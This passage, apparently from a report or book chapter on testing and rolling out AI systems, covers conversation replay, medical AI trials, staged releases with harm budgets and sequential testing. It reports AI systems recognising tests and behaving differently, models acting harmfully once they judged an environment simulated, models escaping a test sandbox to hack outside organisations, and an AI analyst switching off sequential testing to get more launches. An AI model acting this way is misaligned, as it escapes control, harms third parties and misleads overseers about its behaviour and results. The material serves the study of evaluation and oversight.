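To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Both the model and the conversations matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. The largest errors came mostly from that environment. If it had been perfectly faithful, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the answers, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed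 this. The Toronto kidney model failed in a similar way, since the file format did far more damage than the change in patients.

Engineers can probably repair a fault like that more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year. But all four models belong to one series, and people used them in broadly similar ways. If a new version can do something the old one could not, users will start conversations unlike any in the stored traffic. Williams and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence about such jumps in capability.

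The method also stops after a single answer, so it can count fabricated facts but does not show whether anyone believed them or was harmed. A hospital running a similar test would count wrong doses without knowing which ones a nurse would have caught.

### New and rare misbehaviour

The forecasts cover only the kinds of misbehaviour on the list, so Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.00286% or more of GPT-5.4's answers, about 1 in 35,000.

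This threshold follows from the size of the sample, about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. The researchers assume that their audit finds every behaviour that appears at least 10 times. They also assume that there are at most 10 new kinds of behaviour, so the chance of missing at least one that reaches the threshold is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

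The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. How reliable this result is depends on whether the audit finds everything that appears 10 times, and the only evidence that it does is one success. Researchers later ran the audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught calculator hacking, a behaviour new in that model, before release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, so this is little evidence that the audit would catch rarer or subtler behaviours. The test for GPT-5.4 also used real traffic, so users would already have encountered any new misbehaviour by the time the audit found it.

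Replay alone will usually miss rare failures, even those that testers are looking for. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, yet it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations. Statisticians can try to estimate such low rates by extrapolating from more common near-failures.

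### Agents and public conversations

Replay is harder for AI agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over a network. An agent's next step depends on the results of these actions, and engineers usually cannot restore every outside system to the state it was in months ago. They also cannot safely connect an untested agent to live systems, because it might leak data or delete something during the test.

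Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, its coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

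A test that fools the judge model can still give wrong forecasts, because a small difference that the judge overlooks could change what the agent does. A more direct check replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 itself and produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. In this test, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was about to release, misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private data can run similar tests on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three of the models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found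 that errors in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. Old chats contain few tasks of that kind, so an outside auditor can learn something about a chatbot from WildChat but much less about an agent.

### When the system recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is probably being tested. It weakens a test if the system then behaves differently than it would in real use.

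Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of 100 real cases, but in a test it recognises 90% of the cases as artificial and answers those safely. The measured rate will be about 1 in 1,000. A larger test would only measure this wrong rate more precisely. With 100,000 test cases, the tester would see about 100 failures and calculate an upper bound of about 0.12%, roughly an eighth of the true rate. The bound is too low because the usual formula assumes that the chatbot behaves the same way in test cases and real cases.

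Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by giving GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations and 5.1% of replayed ones, but 99% to 100% of records from ordinary tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

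METR (2026), an independent non-profit that assesses advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because evaluation awareness may have weakened them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected that there might be more.

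A model may also behave worse when it believes its environment is simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simulated security exercise in which Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. On a real system, they might have held back or convinced themselves that it was simulated too. Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real use.

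Evaluators can largely avoid the problem of models detecting tests by replaying real conversations or by using shadow operation, where the system receives the same input as it would in use. But ordinary traffic contains very few of the situations that evaluators fear most, such as an agent having both the opportunity and a reason to sabotage its monitoring. To see those situations often enough, evaluators have to invent them, and the model may then detect that it is being tested.

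### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached the open internet during tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three such incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

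Exposure in a test is therefore zero only if the system has no way to act on the outside world, regardless of its instructions. In shadow operation, the hospital group should give the dosing system a read-only copy of the patient data and no way to order drugs. Before the trial begins, a technician should try to place an order from the system's account and confirm that the pharmacy never receives it.

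## Randomised trials of AI advice in medicine

Shadow operation shows how good a system's advice is, but no doctor reads it, so the hospital group still doesn't know what its doctors would do with it. To find out, it has to show some of them the advice. In a *randomised trial*, chance decides which patients, doctors or clinics get the advice. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including confounders that nobody recorded, so a difference in harm that is too large to be due to chance must come from the advice. But exposure is no longer zero, because any patient in the group with advice may get a dose that the system proposed.

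### Advice, decisions and health

The accuracy of advice is how often it is right. Its effect on decisions is what clinicians do differently after seeing it, and its effect on health is how much better or worse patients fare as a result. Accurate advice may not change what clinicians do, and patients' health may stay the same even when decisions improve.

Suppose doctors working alone choose a bad dose in 100 of 1,000 cases. The system proposes a bad dose in only 50, all of them cases the doctors would have got right. If the doctors accept 20% of the system's corrections to their own mistakes, they avoid 20 bad doses. If they also accept 60% of its bad advice, they add 30. Patients now get 110 bad doses instead of 100, although the system alone makes half as many mistakes as the doctors. Accepting bad advice is called *over-reliance*. Ignoring good advice is a bigger problem here, since it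 leaves 80 bad doses that the system would have corrected.

Few researchers have measured the effects of AI advice in real care. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched five databases for studies that gave AI advice to clinicians treating adult medical patients and compared the results with ordinary care. They found only nine. Clinicians' decisions generally improved. In one trial of 22,641 patients, software that reads electrocardiograms raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. The evidence that AI advice improves patients' health is weaker. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four was randomised. In the only randomised trial with death as its main outcome, the effect was concentrated in patients whom the algorithm had rated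 as high-risk.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model found 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

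Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs for the first version from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

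Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version in all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

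Those figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches only 42% of the total. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

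Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version saves lives. Accuracy alone cannot show this, since a mediocre predictor may still help if its alerts reach somebody who acts on them. MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems in their study, had earlier run a randomised trial of a sepsis warning system in its emergency department. According to Case Western Reserve University, the system alerted doctors and pharmacists about patients in one group and hid its alerts about patients in the other. Taj and colleagues report that, among the trial's 598 patients, those in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and had 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the following 28 days instead of 22.5. Yasir Tarabichi, the trial's first author, objected that other recent studies had tested the score "in isolation", which is not how hospitals use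 it. The objection is fair, but a trial of this size at one centre cannot show whether hundreds of other hospitals would get the same benefit, as many of them may have sent the alerts to staff who were too busy to respond.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, run by Lund University, is one of the largest randomised trials of medical AI. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara advised the radiologists by scoring each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marking suspicious areas. The score also determined how many radiologists read the mammogram, with two for a score of 10 and one for any lower score.

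*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The main outcome was *interval cancer*, meaning a breast cancer diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

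The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20, which it narrowly was. But a difference like the observed one would often arise by chance (p = 0.41), so the trial did not establish the claim of fewer missed cancers in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If the control group's rate is taken as exact, the interval ranges from about 620 fewer interval cancers per million women to about 320 more.

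The stronger evidence of benefit is that radiologists found more cancers with 44% less reading work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity, the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. It goes up when radiologists find more cancers, even if interval cancers stay the same, and about two thirds of the rise comes from the extra detections. If some of those cancers would never have caused harm, the patients were treated unnecessarily. The European paper argues that this is not the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Showing that fewer women die would take much longer.

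The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on old mammograms from Norway. The new version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). This suggests the trial's results probably still hold, but the comparison used stored images, so it didn't measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

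### AI Consult in Nairobi

Researchers have studied the accuracy of AI advice and its effects on decisions and health at one company, Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients and prescribe on their own. In February 2024, Penda gave them AI Consult, which sends the notes from a visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns the model's comments. At first, the officers had to click a button to get the comments.

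In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from the summer of 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. Nearly all of its advice followed local guidelines, but the reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). Some errors involved local conditions. For example, the tool flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although levels are normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In 67 of the 115 visits (58%), the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. The clinicians' first notes contained a safety problem in 547 visits, and the tool helped them reduce or remove the risk in 118 of these (22%). Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

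Those two percentages probably exaggerate how much clinicians over-relied on the tool. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. But when the researchers audited the cases rated as major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the clinician then kept the treatment, it counted as following harmful advice, even though the clinician would probably have given it anyway.

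Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it checks every visit in the background. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The drop in diagnostic errors amounts to about one avoided for every 18 visits. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

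The clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Their care may have improved, or they may have learned to write notes that don't trigger warnings. The same doubt applies to the error rates, because the physicians assessed the notes without seeing the patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The research team included employees of both Penda and OpenAI.

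A randomised trial followed between April and July 2025, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who has seen the advice for one patient may remember it when treating the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

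Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). However, some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the result changes direction with the adjustment, it is weak evidence of either benefit or harm. With an interval this wide, the tool would have had to cut the odds by nearly 30% to show a clear benefit.

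The tool did improve the notes, as in the earlier study, and experts more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. One reason health did not clearly improve may be that about 98% of patients did well without the tool. Another may be that clinicians often did not fully follow good advice, which was a bigger problem in this trial than trusting bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

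Some patients can benefit a great deal even when the average effect is close to zero. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician, Njeri, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says she would have missed it on any other day. A trial of this size cannot detect such rare successes or equally rare serious harms.

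### Other trials of language models

Oversight may work better when the person reading the advice is a specialist who can check it. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually caught these fabrications, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. But an earlier trial with 50 physicians, the only language model trial that Taj and colleagues included, found no improvement in diagnostic reasoning.

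Google has also tried AMIE on patients in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better than they would have without the chatbot.

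### What these trials leave open

Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in their summary of the Penda trial, but warn in the same paper that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. If they were right, the tool seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had it, which puts the upper bound on the rate of serious harm at about 1 in 1,600 patients. At that rate, the hypothetical hospital group would seriously harm about 640 patients a year, compared with 100 now. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. The organisers decided not to extend the Penda trial, partly because of the cost. They had also excluded patients who needed emergency care, for whom bad advice would probably be most dangerous.

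Results from one place may not hold in another. Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. But those clinics may have fewer people who would notice bad advice.

The model will change too. Penda designed AI Consult to allow GPT-4o to be replaced with another model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors. A better model would probably give better advice, but since 92% of the red warnings in the trial were already sound, the larger gain would have to come from clinicians acting on them. A more persuasive model might get clinicians to act on more of the sound warnings, but it might also get them to follow its mistakes.

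Fourteen days of follow-up can show whether a fever has gone, but not whether a missed case of high blood pressure leads to a stroke. A three-month trial also cannot show whether clinicians gradually lose the ability to work without the tool, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues name.

### Monitoring after approval

A common reply is that a trial doesn't have to answer all of this, because hospitals and regulators can keep monitoring a system after approval, as they do with new drugs. Monitoring can cover far more patients than any trial, for much longer, and it includes new versions of the system and new hospitals. In principle, then, it can address every gap the Penda trial left.

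Epic's model shows how slow this can be. The first version had been on the market for about three years when university researchers, not Epic, published the large 2021 study of it. The second version had been out for about four years, and 731 hospitals were using it, when Wong and colleagues published the first independent test of it across several health systems. By Epic's own count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the study found that it missed most cases, and nothing had forced them to act on that finding.

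Monitoring also needs reliable outcome data, which often depend on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors miss a case, it isn't counted, and the model appears more accurate than it is. An alert can also prompt the tests and treatment that define a case, and the researchers say this problem has no standard solution. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

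Once every doctor in a hospital has the advice, there is no group without it for comparison. If the hospital group's dosing system raised the number of patients seriously harmed each year from 100 to 130, staff might attribute the increase to a bad winter. Harm that looks like ordinary illness is much harder to notice than unusual harm. The hospital group could keep hiding the advice for a small random share of patients, as MetroHealth did in its trial, but doctors who believe in the system may consider that unfair to those patients.

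Agweyu and colleagues argue that continuous monitoring should be standard, especially since companies often update their models, but they doubt that developers and clinics will do the extra work unless a regulator requires it.

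## Staged release with a limit on total harm

A hospital group that plans to monitor a system after approval can introduce it gradually. In a *staged release*, a small share of users gets the new system while the rest keep the baseline, and the share grows as long as the results stay acceptable. If the group assigns users at random, each stage is a randomised trial with more exposure than the one before. Software engineers call a small first stage a "canary release". *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual order for AI models as shadow operation, then a canary release, then a larger randomised comparison.

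Kohavi (2012), who worked on online experiments at Microsoft, recommended starting with 0.1% of users, checking for serious problems, and raising the share in steps to 50%. The early stages catch the worst faults while few people face them, because large problems show up in small samples. The number of users required rises with the square of the precision, so detecting a change of 0.1% in some measure takes 10,000 times as many users as detecting a change of 10%.

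This is true of common outcomes such as clicks, but less so of rare harms. A first stage of 0.1% would include 1,000 of the hospital group's million patients. Even if the dosing system tripled the rate of serious harm, to 3 in 10,000, the group would expect only 0.3 harmed patients, so it would probably see none.

Drug trials also start small. In a typical first trial of a cancer drug, three patients get a low dose, and the next three get a higher one only if none of the first three has a severe side effect. Such a trial raises the dose each patient gets, and a good result at a low dose is weak evidence about a higher one. A staged release gives more patients the same treatment, so a good result with 1% of patients is direct evidence about 10%, provided that the effect on each patient doesn't depend on how many others get the system.

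### LinkedIn's rules for moving up

Companies long chose their stages by habit. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year and that its staff used more than 300 different sequences of stages in 2015. The experiments spent about as long at 5% of users as at 50%. A long stage with few users can cost more than a short stage with many, even though it seems more cautious. If a new feature lowers revenue by 1%, two weeks at 10% of users lose more money than two days at 50%, and only the larger stage has enough users to reveal the loss.

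The SQR framework (for speed, quality and risk) replaces habit with a formula:

risk = |relative change in a measure| × share of users the feature affects × share who would get it next

Suppose a feature that affects half of all users changes some measure by 2%. Giving it to 10% of users carries a risk of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001. LinkedIn sets a risk limit for each measure and moves to the largest of five shares of users (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%) that keeps the risk within that limit. At 50%, the groups with and without the feature are equal in size, which gives the most precise comparison, so the feature stays there for at least a week before it can go to everyone.

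The formula treats increases and decreases the same way, because an apparent improvement can be a sign of harm. Kohavi describes a bug in Microsoft's Bing search engine that produced very poor search results. Searches rose by over 10% and revenue by over 30%, because users had to search more often and found the adverts relatively useful.

Xu and colleagues tested the rules on data from 484 past experiments. The rules would have stopped 29% of them before they reached 50% of users, and the rest would have reached that level in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took. But the rules allow up to a 20% chance of moving to the next stage when the risk is above the limit, compared with 1% for wrongly stopping. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, Xu and colleagues recommend moving to the next stage. That is reasonable for a website that can quickly withdraw a bad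 feature, but a hospital should stay at the current stage until the evidence is clear.

### A budget for the whole release

SQR judges each stage separately, so harm that is tolerable at every stage could add up to a great deal. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) instead set one limit on total harm for the entire release. They knew of no work on clinical trials that had set such a limit on adverse effects.

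Before the release, the organisers choose a *harm budget* B, the total extra harm that they decide not to exceed, and a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. The cost of stage t is the summed effect on the people who get the new system:

cₜ = Σ [ Hᵢ(new) − Hᵢ(old) ]

Here Hᵢ(new) is the harm to person i with the new system and Hᵢ(old) is the harm the same person would have suffered without it. (Li and colleagues measure benefit instead of harm, so their signs are reversed.) The release must satisfy

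Pr( c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T < B ) ≥ 1 − δ

where T is the number of stages. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the algorithm estimates the cost from the comparison group. Before each stage, it does the following:

1. Assign the stage a part Δₜ of the tolerance, so that (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T) is at least 1 − δ. With δ = 5% and ten equal stages, each Δₜ is about 0.51%.
2. Use all the results so far to estimate the extra harm per person, the uncertainty of that estimate, and how much of the budget is already gone.
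3. Calculate, for each possible size of the next stage, the probability that the total cost will exceed B by the end of it.
4. Choose the largest size for which this probability is no more than Δₜ, up to half of the people available. If even the smallest stage is too risky, nobody gets the new system.

If outcomes are roughly normally distributed, the last two steps reduce to solving a quadratic equation. When Δₜ is 0.51%, the predicted total harm plus 2.57 standard deviations must fit within the budget.

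Suppose the hospital group allows 500 extra cases of nausea over ten stages. In the first stage, 1,000 patients get the system's doses and 1,000 get the doctors' doses, and 50 in each group have nausea. The best estimate of the extra harm is zero, give or take about one percentage point. The algorithm then allows about 19,000 patients in the next stage. If 70 patients had nausea with the system instead of 50, the estimate would be 2 extra cases per 100 patients, and the algorithm would allow about 9,600.

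In that second case, the group would be expanding a system that looks harmful because the extra nausea is still within the budget. The budget limits the total harm of a release, but it doesn't require the group to stop as soon as the system looks worse than the baseline, so the group needs a separate rule for that.

Organisers can also hold back part of the budget for later stages. Li and colleagues found in simulations that this speeds up the release of a feature that starts out harmful and improves from stage to stage, because more of the budget is left when the feature becomes good.

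### What the algorithm assumes

The most important assumption is that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else gets the new system, which is called no *interference*. The navigation app that sends drivers down a side street violates this assumption. A first stage with 1% of drivers would show a benefit, so the algorithm would move to a much larger stage, which would cause the traffic jam.

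It also assumes that people's outcomes are independent of each other. A software fault that gives every patient on the system the wrong dose on the same morning would break this assumption, and the calculated probability of exceeding the budget could be far too low.

The effect must also stay roughly constant or improve between stages. Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases in each of several situations, with a tolerance of 5%. With four different distributions of outcomes, the releases exceeded the budget only about 1.2% of the time, so the algorithm was fairly cautious. It exceeded the tolerance when the effect got worse at every stage, because it kept choosing sizes based on earlier, better results. In a hospital, this could happen if doctors checked the system's doses carefully at first and gradually stopped.

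The basic algorithm can also miss rare harms. Suppose that 10,000 patients get the system, 10,000 don't, and none of the 20,000 suffers serious harm. This would happen about one time in seven if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 with or without the system. The variance calculated from these results is zero, so the algorithm would treat the system as certainly harmless and offer it to half of all patients. Li and colleagues provide a more conservative version for outcomes that are far from normally distributed, but it needs a realistic model of the harm, which the group may not have.

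### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Organisers of a staged release want to look at the results every day to stop harm early, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at a sample size chosen in advance. With a single look, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of trials of a harmless system. If the analyst looks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first alarming result, the false alarm rate rises to about 19%, because the difference between the two groups fluctuates by chance and each look is another opportunity for a large fluctuation to trigger the alarm.

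Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) report in *Always Valid Inference* that continuous checking can more than double the false alarm rate by 10,000 observations. An analyst who never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually. In a hospital, the opposite error, mistaking a harmful system for a safe one, is more dangerous. If the group moves to a larger stage on the first day that the system looks safe enough, it is more likely to expand a harmful system that looked safe by chance.

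A *sequential test* lets analysts check the results as often as they like. Johari and colleagues use one based on a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the data if the new system has an effect, averaged over possible effect sizes, and the denominator is the probability of the data if it has none. The ratio starts at 1, and the analyst raises the alarm only if it reaches 20. If there is no effect, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar in a fair game and cannot go into debt. The gambler's chance of ever holding 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 dollars would make a profit on average and the game would not be fair. So the false alarm rate is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks.

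A *confidence sequence* applies the same idea to estimates. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value with 95% probability at one planned moment. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one, so a borderline harm takes longer to confirm.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation of surveys in which nothing had any effect, with results checked after every tenth respondent. These repeated checks severely inflated the false alarm rate of ordinary tests, while the rate for sequential tests stayed below 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built sequential testing into its commercial software for experiments.

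These methods are easy to abandon because they make it harder to declare success. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an AI system that develops rules for analysing online experiments. The system turned sequential testing on, then turned it off after a performance report showed far fewer launches. Some of the versions whose error rate exceeded 5% had turned off sequential testing while still checking results every day.

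The choice of measure also matters, because an average can miss an increase in extreme cases. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, point out that a new version of Netflix's software could leave the average wait for a film unchanged while making very long waits more common. Their test therefore compares the whole distribution of waiting times, not just the average. Similarly, the hospital group's average dose error could stay the same while large errors became more common.

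Even a valid test can only detect harm that has already appeared. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) examines software that slowly uses up a device's memory and crashes some devices within minutes but others only after hours. Delays in medicine can be much longer. If half the hospital group's patients get the system's doses and kidney damage takes 30 days to show, about 41,000 patients will have had those doses before the first case appears.

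### How fast a release can grow

A simpler calculation illustrates how much depends on the size of the harm budget. It does not come from Li and colleagues or another published source. It concerns a harm that hardly ever occurs under the baseline policy, such as a dose a thousand times too high, so the group can attribute any case it sees to the system.

If nobody has suffered the harm in N cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/N (the derivation is in the next section). At that rate, the expected number of harms among m patients in the next stage is 3m/N. If the group allows b expected harms, the next stage can have at most bN/3 patients.

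Suppose 10,000 patients have already received the system's doses without this harm, and the group allows 10 expected harms per stage. The next stage can include 10 × 10,000 / 3, or about 33,000 patients, which brings the total to 43,000. As long as nobody suffers the harm, the total can grow to 188,000 and then to 814,000. One more stage would cover the rest of the hospital group's million patients.

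If the group allows only 0.01 expected harms, which is roughly a 1% chance of a single case, the next stage after 10,000 patients can include only 33 more. The total then grows by a third of one percent per stage. At one stage a week, the total would take about four years to double and more than 26 years to reach a million patients.

| Expected harms allowed per stage | Next stage after 10,000 patients | Growth of the total per stage | Stages needed to reach 1,000,000 |
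|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33,333 | 333% | 4 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 33% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 333 | 3.3% | 141 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 0.33% | 1,384 |

Staged release therefore works well when the group can tolerate a few cases of a harm, but hardly at all when it can tolerate none, because the only evidence about the harm comes from exposed patients. To show that a larger stage is safe enough, the group first needs many patients who have come through unharmed, and a very low limit on total harm prevents it from exposing that many.

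The calculation does not subtract the expected harms from earlier stages. Each stage gets a new allowance of 10, so three stages could produce 30 expected harms. If a single allowance of 10 were split equally among the three stages, the total would reach only about 94,000 instead of 814,000. The calculation also does not adjust for checking the results repeatedly. This is not a problem if the group ends the release at the first harm. But if it continues after a harm or two and recalculates the bound each time, the chance that at least one of the bounds is too low can rise above 5%.

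The first 10,000 patients also need a separate justification, because they got the system before earlier use could provide an upper bound on the risk. Shadow operation can rule out some gross errors beforehand, but otherwise the main protection is the small size of the group.

### Scheduling later updates

Engineers will soon update a system that has reached everyone, and each new version could be worse than the one it replaces. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that staged release has had little formal study for models whose data are changing. If engineers retrain a dosing system because its patients have changed, the same change may have corrupted the new training data, and the patients may keep changing while the engineers compare the old and new versions.

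Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, plan a series of updates in advance. They call an update unsafe if it lowers the average result in the population, and they set a budget ε for the expected number of unsafe updates. For every pair of versions, they use past training runs to estimate the probability that the later version is worse than the earlier one. An algorithm then finds the schedule with the best expected results, subject to the probabilities for its updates adding up to no more than ε. For example, a budget of 0.1 could cover one update with a 7% chance of being worse and another with a 3% chance.

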